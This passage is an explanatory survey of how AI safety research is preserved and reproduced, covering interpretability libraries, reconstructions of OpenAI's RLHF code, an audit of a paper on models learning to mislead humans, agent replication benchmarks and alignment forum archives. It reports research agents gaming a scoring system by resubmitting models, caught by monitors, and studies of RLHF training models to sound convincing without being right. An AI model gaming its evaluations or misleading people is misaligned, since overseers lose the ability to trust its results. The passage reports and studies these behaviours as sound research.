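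Murano, the newest of these libraries, stores a whole experiment as an ordered series of steps, such as recording activations, patching them and scoring the result. Each step lists its inputs and outputs. This preserves the order of the work, which researchers otherwise tend to scatter across several scripts.

| Library | People and funding | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight | A university-led team; the US National Science Foundation funds its associated remote service, NDIF | A general way to read and change activations in original model code |
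| nnterp | Clément Dumas, then at the MATS research programme and a French university | Common names for model parts, and tests of whether they work |
| circuit-tracer | Hanna and Piotrowski, with support from Anthropic's fellowship programme | Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, in a form others can run |
| SAELens | Bloom and three co-authors; the code is now in an account belonging to Decode Research | Methods for training and using sparse autoencoders |
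| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin, its creator, and collaborators | Features, labels and saved circuits |
| Murano | A laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with German federal and state funding | The sequence of steps in an experiment |

### Murano's two reproductions

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested Murano by repeating selected parts of two published studies. One was the GPT-2 experiment on Mary and John, in which Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output and two that work against it. When the team tested all the heads with Murano, patching the same three lowered the score most, and patching the same two raised it most. Excluding setup, the test took 17 statements of code in Murano and 35 when the team wrote it directly in NNsight.

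A more detailed finding replicated only partly. The original study had also reported a set of heads that influence where the three name-copying heads attend. Patching that influence lowered the score for two of the three, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted sentences, but raised it by 4.9% for the third. Replacing the outputs of all three name-copying heads with averages barely changed the score, from 3.484 to 3.520. The change may have been small because of the backup heads Wang and colleagues had found, which take over when the main ones are missing.

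The other study, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, looked for a "truth direction" in the activations of Llama 2. Murano computed it as

d = (mean activation for true statements) − (mean activation for false statements)

Adding d while the model processes a false statement should push it toward answering "TRUE", and subtracting d while it processes a true one should push it toward "FALSE". The score is the share of the usual gap between true and false statements that the push covers, so 1 means the whole gap. Murano scored 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones matched the original less closely. Across 24 comparisons, their accuracy differed from the published figures by up to 10.53 percentage points.

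The Darmstadt team shares no authors with either study, so both results favour the record explanation. The GPT-2 test was fairly easy, though, because that experiment has become a standard teaching example, and the TransformerLens README links to a tutorial that rebuilds it with exercises and solutions. Few abandoned projects have that much help available.

### Depending on one or two people

Around September 2024, a scan by the security company Snyk found 90 contributors to TransformerLens but only one maintainer for its published package. On Manifund, a supporter of Meyer's application counted more than 500 public code projects that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Contributors can fix individual bugs, but somebody has to review their changes, decide which ones fit and publish a release. The queue that Meyer inherited built up because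 nobody had time for this work.

A library also depends on the maintainers of the libraries it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each maintainer has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A tool that needs three libraries with one maintainer each then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of them loses its maintainer within a year. Murano reaches models through nnterp, which Dumas wrote alone and which needs NNsight. The default version of circuit-tracer described in 2025 builds on HookedTransformer. If it still does when the TransformerLens maintainers remove HookedTransformer, someone will have to adapt circuit-tracer, keep it on an old TransformerLens release, or use its NNsight version, which was slower and still experimental.

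Some changes have made TransformerLens less dependent on individuals. Its code moved from Nanda's personal account to one in the project's name, so a new maintainer doesn't need the founder's account. The project's *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how outsiders can add a model from their own package without waiting for a maintainer to accept it. This lets them keep up with new models even if the main project slows down, but it doesn't let them repair the core.

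The redesign may also make the library break sooner if no one maintains it. The wrapped code changes whenever Hugging Face changes it, and version 5 of the company's software required repairs throughout the library. The old implementation needed repairs too, but it was probably less affected by such changes because TransformerLens contained its own copy of each model's calculations. A team that expects to disband soon might therefore prefer a small, self-contained copy of the one model it studied, although a wrapper is better for a project with an active maintainer.

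### Whether the tools steer the research

A popular library may also narrow what people study, because the models and methods it supports take much less effort to use. Hanna and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They found many libraries for training sparse autoencoders and similar networks, and plenty of research that used them, but few libraries for assembling the resulting features into circuits, and few researchers who did so. They attribute the shortage of circuit research to the lack of tools, but they had developed a new tool themselves, which gave them a reason to favor that explanation.

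Gaps in support can also last because nobody complains about them. TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, a family of language models that aren't transformers, but its standard verification tests exclude Mamba because they were written for a transformer's components. The maintainers plan to revisit this if related models become a priority or a user asks. Researchers who find Mamba awkward to study may choose another model without asking for better support.

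Developers tend to build tools for work that people already want to do, so a match between popular tools and popular topics doesn't show which came first. Researchers also move away from well-supported methods, as Google DeepMind's team did when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The jump from 200 supported models to about 9,000 makes it possible to check whether missing support was holding researchers back. If it was, studies should now spread to many more kinds of model. If most studies in two years are still about GPT-2 and a few Llama and Gemma models, habit or convenience probably mattered more than missing support.

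## Replications: what strangers can rebuild from papers and code

Murano's two reproductions relied on maintained software and models that anyone can still download. People trying to reproduce abandoned projects often have much less to work with. OpenAI released its first code for fine-tuning language models with human feedback (RLHF) in 2019, and several of the people behind it, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later left the company. In 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, who had not worked on the original, tried to reproduce its results with newer software.

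### Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a replication of OpenAI's work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model. OpenAI had used PPO to make small models continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise texts.

The three first had to get the old code running so they could compare theirs with it. Part of OpenAI's text data was missing or corrupt, so they substituted similar public datasets. The code needed version 1 of TensorFlow, which wouldn't work on newer A100 chips. It also needed eight chips at once, and V100 chips with 16 GB of memory were too small. They therefore needed eight V100 chips with 32 GB each, a combination that only Amazon rented out, at about $31 an hour.

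The Hugging Face team then wrote a new version in PyTorch. Once they had matched about twenty details, its learning curves on the two style tasks were almost identical to the original's. OpenAI's paper gave some of these details, such as a fixed score of −1 for any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens (pieces of words). For others, such as dividing the model's logits by the sampling temperature, Hugging Face cites only lines of code. When the team left out that division in an informal test, the model drifted from its starting point too quickly and performed worse.

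One important difference came from the software libraries underneath. Both versions used Adam, a common algorithm that decides how far to move each weight. A weight's gradient shows which way to move it and how strongly the result depends on it. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A small constant, ε, keeps the result from exploding when v is close to zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects for this, but the two libraries treat ε differently when they do so:

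PyTorch: step = α · [m_t / (1 − β1^t)] · √(1 − β2^t) / (√v_t + ε√(1 − β2^t))

TensorFlow: step = α · [m_t / (1 − β1^t)] · √(1 − β2^t) / (√v_t + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, t is the step number, and β1 and β2 control how slowly the averages change. With the usual β2 of 0.999, √(1 − β2) is about 0.032, so PyTorch's last term is about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's at step 1. It is ten times smaller at step 10 and about three times smaller at step 100, and the gap gradually closes after that.

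Suppose ε is 0.00001 and a weight's first gradient is also 0.00001. PyTorch moves the weight by half the learning rate, while TensorFlow moves it by about 3% of the learning rate, a sixteenth as far. If the gradient is 0.01, the two steps differ by only about 3%. The mismatch therefore matters mainly for weights with tiny gradients early in training, and it produces no error message.

To isolate the effect, the team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from the original code and used them to test the new one. These are the measurements after the first two rounds of training:

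| Measurement | OpenAI's code | Ordinary PyTorch Adam | Adam rewritten in TensorFlow's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Share of changes that PPO had to limit | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. By that measure, ordinary PyTorch moved them about six times as far as the original code had. Hugging Face found that this made little difference to a small GPT-2 model but caused large spikes during training of the biggest one.

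OpenAI's researchers could have written down their version of the formula in one line, but they had no reason to, because it only mattered once someone changed libraries. Their successors could trace the problem because they had a working copy of the original program to compare with their own, number by number. With only the paper, they would have seen an unstable training run and had little idea where to look for the cause.

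The reconstruction is strong evidence for the record explanation, since nobody from OpenAI appears in the acknowledgements. It is weaker evidence against Naur, because the team copied the program's behaviour without trying to extend it.

The team failed to reproduce the summarisation results. A training run took almost four days, cost about $3,000, and used only around 30% of the chips' capacity. The reward went up, but the model never became the "smart copier" OpenAI had described, which picked out useful sentences from the text. The replacement data may have contributed, but it is hard to tell without the original files.

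### Summaries, a year later

The next year, Huang and four other collaborators got summarisation working by starting from a different OpenAI project. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. OpenAI had released more for this project than for the earlier one, including code, people's preferences between summaries, and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

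The group wrote its own code for Pythia, a family of open models, and listed more than 20 details that mattered. One concerns the marker that tells a model its text is finished. Programmers often use the same marker as filler to pad short texts to a standard length. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the model may never learn to stop. The group used separate markers for endings and filler, and its final models always ended their summaries.

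Code can also settle what a paper leaves unclear. The 2020 paper describes the reward model's random starting weights as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the model's width, but the code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo in the paper, though it may not be one. The second number in this notation is usually a variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) means a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), so the paper and the code agree if the code's number is a standard deviation. But a reader who took the paper's number for a standard deviation would start with weights far too small, and could only find out by checking the code.

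As in OpenAI's work, larger models wrote better summaries. The versions with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also beat OpenAI's released model, as judged by GPT-3.5, but that comparison is less informative because both were larger than OpenAI's model. The group used a single learning rate, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate one at each stage. It also trained each model from four random starting points and reported all the runs, including those that failed. This makes the new version easier for others to take over than the original. But Huang led both reconstructions, so the second also benefited from skills that a newcomer wouldn't have had.

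### An error that only the code revealed

Later researchers can also use released code to discover that a result is weaker than it looked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, reported that standard RLHF practices can unintentionally make a model better at convincing people it is right without making it right more often. Other researchers then cited the paper as a naturally occurring example of misalignment.

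Three researchers used the paper's code to repeat the study with AI feedback in place of human feedback. In one task, the model answers a question about a long story by choosing A or B and arguing for its choice. As in the paper, the reward model's scores went up during training while the answers became slightly less accurate. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that came with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the original researchers had not known.

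They found the likely reason in the code. It cut every story to 482 tokens, although the Llama 2 model in the experiment could read 4,096. For most questions the remaining text didn't contain the answer, so the model had to guess and then invent evidence. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The paper didn't mention that the stories were cut or that the reward model worked without them.

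The code also left out supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers, so the auditors had to write their own version from the authors' general descriptions. This matters for the paper's other task, programming, because some of the example solutions were longer than the model's output limit. The missing code either cut those solutions short, which would have taught the model to write incomplete programs, or left them whole, which would have taught it to write programs longer than it could output. The released code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems before the end.

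For the story task, the auditors switched to a model that could read more text, gave the full story to both it and the reward model, and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it did not fall during training as it had in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains much of the problem, but the new model or the added reasoning must account for some of the change. The auditors' test does not support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible.

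The replication covered only one of the paper's three set-ups and did not include its experiments with human judges. It was done on an academic budget, and each run took about three days on eight A100 chips.

The original researchers replied that several popular training frameworks cut long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Earlier studies had done something similar, but the auditors pointed out that the judges in those studies had other ways to check an argument. The researchers stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

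The second choice is easier to defend than the first, because human raters often can't check everything. But a model that can't read the story it has to answer questions about is an odd example of standard practice. Someone who read only the paper couldn't have judged either choice. The auditors could also ask the authors which choices were deliberate, which successors to a closed team may not be able to do.

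Audits like this may soon take much less work. A reader of the audit asked Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code. It found the cut-off texts and reported some possible errors in the PPO part, though the reader had not checked those errors. The audit was already public, so the model may have drawn on it.

### How often a paper is enough

These cases don't show how often strangers succeed. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, recorded attempts to implement methods from 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff did not look at the authors' code, and counted an attempt as a success if the new program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. By that standard, 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

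Raff emailed the authors of 50 papers, often about confusing notation or missing steps and settings.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one author replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| No author replied | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Raff did not contact them | 205 | 139 | 68% |

The last row follows by subtraction and may include papers for which Raff couldn't find an author's current address. If the row is taken at face value, the written record alone was enough for about two thirds of its papers. The 50 papers in the other rows were probably harder than average, because Raff needed to ask about them. His success with those papers depended almost entirely on getting an answer.

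The reply may not explain all of the difference. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that hearing back may have made it easier to keep going. Still, the gap is large enough that a team that is shutting down should give readers an address that will keep working, since a company email account is usually closed when the job ends.

Raff also found that papers were easier to reproduce if they listed their training settings or had more tables, and harder if they had more equations per page. The strongest predictor was readability, but Raff measured it by how many readings it took to write an implementation, so the result is partly circular. Papers with released code were no easier to reproduce, but Raff avoided using that code, so this means only that authors who release code don't seem to write more complete papers.

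The year of publication made no significant difference either. Unlike old software, an old paper was about as easy to work from as a recent one. But Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one, which is a bad sign for research on very large models.

One person made all 255 attempts, and chose many of the methods for a personal software library. Some of these were well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explain. A few of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more time, since the longest successful one took four and a half years, on and off.

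### AI agents as replicators

AI agents make this kind of test easier to repeat, because many of them can try to replicate the same paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, gave agents 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and forbade them to use the authors' code. One of the papers is an interpretability study of how a fine-tuning method makes a model's answers less toxic.

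The OpenAI team worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, weighted by importance. A grader runs the agent's code on a clean machine, and the score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. The agents also received clarifications that the authors wrote for the test, which makes PaperBench a little easier than inheriting an abandoned project, where nobody may be left to clear up ambiguities.

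The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Giving o1 different instructions and preventing it from stopping early raised its score to 24.4%. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also tried some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans passed it after about a day. Starace and colleagues did not expect even the authors' own code to get full marks, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs.

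Scores have since more than doubled on Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the grader reads the agent's code without running it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4%. In August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published scores of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. Current models can evidently turn a paper into code that looks right to a grader. But in the 2025 tests, o1's scores on this version were only weakly related to its scores when the code had to run. The original code for almost all of the papers is also online, so newer models may have seen it in training.

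In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how each kind of release affects reproduction. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference, and sorted them by what their authors had made public. For each paper, they picked one number for an agent to reproduce by running its own experiment.

| What the authors released | Share of papers in a larger conference sample | Best agent's success rate |
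|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code, with public data | 13% | 15% |

The pattern supports releasing as much as possible, though authors who release everything may also choose simpler experiments. The four agents were not the strongest available, and they tried each paper only once. Stronger agents would probably do better at all three levels. On an older test where agents only have to rerun code already known to work, recent models score close to the maximum. In a small randomised experiment on real reproduction tasks, people worked about twice as fast with an agent as without.

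Failed attempts in RECLAIM used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most of the agents gave up or finished with plenty left. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Huang's team found the Adam problem by making such checks.

Outside machine learning, papers leave out more of what someone needs to rebuild the work. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, has 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Agents get the paper, a task description and the right simulation software, but have to choose many of the physical and numerical settings themselves. The best of ten set-ups, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fully reproduced 14% of the tasks. Average scores for partial progress ranged from about 28% to 59%. A simulation can run without errors and produce believable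 numbers for the wrong physical system, much as the model in the story task produced believable arguments about text it had never read.

### A test on interpretability research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator for mechanistic interpretability research. It reads a project's report, runs its code and tries the findings on new examples or models. They used it on 30 projects. Ten were an AI agent's attempts to replicate published research, ten were the agent's answers to open questions, and ten were code releases written by people.

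More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this figure overstates the problem because each project had to pass a long checklist in three separate evaluations, and an agent had done 20 of the projects. The causes are familiar from shared libraries, such as missing packages, models that wouldn't load, and arrays with unexpected shapes. Some failures were more serious. In one replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 when repeating the analysis. The agent had used only some of the examples and had not explained which.

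Three of the study's authors checked the projects independently, spending 2.2 hours on each. They found 87 failures, and the evaluator caught 67 of them, along with 51 that the humans had missed. When Bai and colleagues let the evaluator read a project's files but not run the code, its agreement with the humans fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

### Agents that start from the literature

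Replicators know what result they are looking for, but many successors have only a problem and some papers. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of AI agents in that position, after trying agents on weak-to-strong generalization in April. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten common problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests).

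1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and propose ways to train a small open model.
3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper before it sees any results. A monitor rejects the method if the paper and code disagree, or if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run.
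4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it.
5. The agents post their code and results in a shared forum, then start again with a fresh session and a file of notes. They continue for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test works like performance gap recovered (PGR) in the weak-to-strong studies, except that the gap runs from the original model's score to a perfect one. The agents try to increase the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which rewards methods that help on all of them. With two tests, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

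The best method for each problem closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. Each of these methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

Anthropic also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. But this compares the best of many agent attempts with the typical human proposal. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human one, and the humans had no chance to test and improve their proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison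 isn't direct. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

The agents relied heavily on other people's published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers required more novelty, the agents found methods that did at least as well on the main tests. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

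Chen and colleagues also tested the system on sycophancy with parts removed. The agents closed 20.7% of the gap without the literature survey, compared with 29.4% with it. Without the forum, they closed 17.1%, compared with 23.3%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. These are single runs, and the scores for the two comparison runs differ by about six points, as much as the apparent effect of the forum. The results suggest that a good summary of earlier work helps, but they don't establish how much.

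As in the April study, the agents had only written sources to work from, including any methods Claude had learned about in training. This favours the record explanation, although people still chose the problems and built the system.

The rule that a paper must match its code would be useful well beyond AI agents. A similar check on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* would probably have caught the 482-token limit before publication. Anthropic has released the code for the whole system, so other groups could try it on their own work.

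### Results that nobody published

A literature survey can only include what people wrote down, and researchers publish successes far more often than failures. If 20 groups try a training method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading good result, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one group gets such a result. If only the successes are published, a later researcher will find a paper or two in favour of the method and nothing against it.

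Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI researchers will make this problem worse because they can act on a biased literature so quickly. Chauhan defines the null result gap as

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or hold up in replication)

Published psychology papers report success for about 92% of their hypotheses, but only about 36% of results held up in a large replication project, a gap (Δ) of roughly 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates of this gap are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. There is no estimate for alignment research.

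Chauhan then estimates how much an AI system might add to the bias. It might favour papers with positive results when it searches (a factor of 1.4), make the evidence sound more certain when it summarises them (1.3), and prefer confident ideas when it chooses what to pursue (1.2). These factors multiply to about 2.2. They are guesses informed by studies of other systems, and nobody has measured them in an AI researcher, so the total only illustrates how small biases might compound. An agent that tests its ideas, as Anthropic's did, also has a chance to correct what it read.

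Chauhan worries about "confident rediscovery", where a system proposes a failed idea as a promising new one because it found only the early, positive papers. Databases of negative results would help, and Chauhan proposes using them to train AI researchers. Such a database would need documents like Google DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders.

Even people who study replication leave gaps in the record. Raff released the data without the papers' names, to avoid embarrassing authors over one person's failed attempt. As a result, a researcher about to spend months on one of the 93 papers Raff couldn't reproduce has no way of knowing about the failure. Raff also didn't record the reason for each failure at the time. The auditors of the RLHF paper contacted its first author with early results, then delayed publication for months, partly because they couldn't afford more experiments. Anyone who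 built on the paper during the delay did so without their warning.

Anthropic's agents kept a better record for one another by posting weak results as well as strong ones to a forum, each with its code and a description written before the result was known. If Anthropic published all 1,601 entries with their scores, later researchers would have an unusually complete list of what didn't work on small models.

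The harm from an unreported failure depends on how much time and compute others need to repeat it. Anthropic's agents could repeat someone's failed approach in about half an hour on one chip. A single run took the auditors three days on eight chips, often after waiting several more days for the chips.

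## Forum posts, archives and retired models: what stays readable

Anthropic's agents posted their weak results to a forum of their own, while human alignment researchers have a public one. LessWrong grew out of a blog that the Future of Humanity Institute helped start, and it hosts posts on many subjects. In 2018, its team launched the AI Alignment Forum for alignment research alone. In the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team wrote that it hoped the new site would become "the archive and library of the field".

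### How a post enters the record

Almost anyone can post on LessWrong, but the AI Alignment Forum is very selective. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could publish there directly and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. Non-members have to submit their posts for review, and the forum promises them a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. The post appears on LessWrong immediately in either case, so a rejected post reaches fewer readers but is still part of the public record.

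Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member of the Alignment Forum. In reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator explained that the team accepts hardly any applications and prefers to invite people.

Tags and links help readers follow a line of work over time. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), posted on 4 December 2026, reviews the past year's work and sets out plans for 2027. The post appears on both sites under the tag "Research Agendas" and links to similar reviews from 2025, 2024 and 2022. Byrnes notes that the background section is last year's text with minor updates. Someone who took over this research could see which plans changed each year, which is hard to do with an agenda published once and never updated.

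Corrections often go in the comments, where readers can miss them. The reading list in the Alignment Forum's own introduction, for example, has not changed despite two useful warnings in the comments. One reader, who had followed the list literally in late 2021, commented that the first item was a confusing place to start. A later comment points out that the list is even more out of date now and includes nothing on interpretability.

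LessWrong also tries to separate human and machine writing. The policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text from a language model in marked blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its check for such text. Code is exempt. The blocks may help later readers tell whether an odd phrase reflects the author's view or a model's wording.

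The main alternatives to forum posts are machine learning conferences and arXiv, a server where researchers release papers before or instead of peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

| | Alignment Forum | arXiv | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members and site staff | Moderators, who check that a paper is on topic and looks like research | Reviewers from the same field |
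| Usual wait | None for members, up to three days for others | A few days | Three months or more |
| Where objections appear | Under the post | In other papers or on other websites | In the reviews, which only some conferences publish |
| How authors correct mistakes | They edit the post or add a comment | They add a new version, and the old one stays online | They publish a correction or a new paper |

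### The yearly review

LessWrong also has a slower check, a yearly review of old posts. According to its list of past reviews, the site has held one every year since November 2019, when it launched a review of posts from 2018. The latest covers posts from 2024, and *Are we full of bullshit?*, its opening announcement, describes its three stages.

1. Users nominate posts that they still think are important. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
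2. For a month, users write reviews of the nominated posts. A post needs at least one.
3. Users vote again, after at least skimming the reviews.

Each user has 500 points, and a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45, so strongly backing a single favourite takes disproportionately many points. But LessWrong then multiplies each vote by the user's ordinary voting power, which grows with the karma other users have given them. People with high standing on the site therefore have more say over which posts are remembered.

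*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* shows how few posts get this second look. Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, on all subjects, and nominated 671 of them. Of those, 196 received a review and a positive vote total, and 50 made the site's "Best of" collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. About 86% of the posts were not nominated, so for most of the archive, readers have only the original votes and comments to judge a post by.

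LessWrong's review preserves some disagreement. When the site features a winning post, it also displays any critical review of that post that got at least ten points from readers. A popular post on AI control, for example, now appears with a critic's reply.

Some users doubt that the process catches errors. One commented under the announcement that the process looks for the best posts, whereas finding mistakes would mean looking for popular posts that turned out to be false. Another pointed out that a post needs one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps the post advance and may do better to say nothing. A defender replied that anyone can find overrated posts by comparing their original votes with the review results. That works only if enough people voted in the review, because a low result can also mean that nobody remembered the post.

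Raemon, who helps run LessWrong's review, explains that users can import outside work, including arXiv papers, and nominate it alongside the site's own posts.

### Counting the literature

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful attempt to measure this literature. The group first collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. It then trained a document classifier to recognise alignment research and used it to find 4,621 more papers on arXiv.

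Forum posts made up 75% of the first collection but only 29% of the enlarged one. The share fell because Kirchner and colleagues drew the field's boundary more widely, adding many papers whose authors may not have thought of themselves as doing alignment research. Neither figure shows how much work exists only as forum posts, because some posts announce or summarise papers and the researchers did not match posts to papers.

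They found that theory was mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so if both forums went offline, theoretical projects like MIRI's would probably lose more of their record than work on training methods would.

*Unintentional AI safety research* also cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. This suggests that a lot of work appeared there first, but those respondents may also have shared work elsewhere, and the survey is four years old.

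Kirchner's group released its collection, and volunteers expanded it into the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which holds the full text of 14,271 documents. The sources include arXiv, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 17 blogs and websites, reading lists and videos. Anyone can download it, so it works as a partial backup if a blog disappears.

StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* records the number of comments on each forum post but not the comments themselves. A successor who relied on it could see that a post had 40 comments without learning that one of them pointed out a mistake in the proof. The volunteers have also struggled to keep the dataset current. In August 2024, the newest file on its page was nine months old.

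*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer collection based on papers. Its author, a former financial trader new to the field, wanted a better way to find datasets and earlier work.

1. Claude searched for AI safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350.
2. The author gathered every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all.
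3. Claude picked out roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, then read, summarised and tagged them.

The database has since grown to almost 4,000 papers. It is much easier to search than the original literature, but its citation rule leaves out most blog and forum posts. At first it also contained nothing from Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits thread. A former member of the team behind the Transformer Circuits thread said that the web versions of its papers hold many extra results, and that its monthly updates are worth keeping too. Archives, like software libraries, can depend on one busy person. When readers suggested adding posts from the older dataset, someone who works on its code replied that the public copy was out of date and that they were the main bottleneck.

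The citation rule would also exclude from the database a researcher who solved an alignment problem without citing three of the papers on the starting list.

### A separate venue and its critics

Critics think alignment researchers overlook existing work because they publish in their own venues and mostly read each other. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text. They say many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that most academics, in turn, dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently.

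A new researcher who reads only the forums may spend months on a method that another field tested years ago. An academic with the skills to continue an abandoned project may never see it, or may not trust it without a reviewed paper.

Krueger asked people outside academia why they didn't write up their work for machine learning conferences, and condensed their answers into a short dialogue in *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that nobody had the time, energy or motivation to learn. Transformer presents these as the reasons such researchers tend to give, but Krueger calls the dialogue a "stylized" account of a few conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common each reason is.

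The first answer is a good reason to skip a paper only while the team exists, because afterwards the people who need the details are strangers.

Krueger also suggests that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to them. Krueger labels this suggestion cynical, and several commenters disagreed with it. One pointed out that readers only have to follow a link to the Alignment Forum, and that forum posts are often easier to read than papers. Another thought the simplest explanation was that people find the publication process boring and exaggerate its drawbacks. Krueger's suggestion fits better where a post gives the conclusion but not the method, as in Collins's laser case.

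The complaint about rediscovery also came up in the longer discussion of *Publish or perish* on LessWrong. One outsider had been reading posts on "semiotic physics", which as far as they could tell applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models. They thought the work was important, but that its authors wrote as if nobody had tried it before.

#### What posts record that papers leave out

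A researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong argued that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public, so a later reader can learn much more from the discussion of a post. Another commenter feared that for some projects, getting results into a conference would cut the time left for research by half or more. This commenter had also written to researchers about their neuroscience papers and sometimes heard back that nobody outside the researchers' own circle had ever read the paper so closely.

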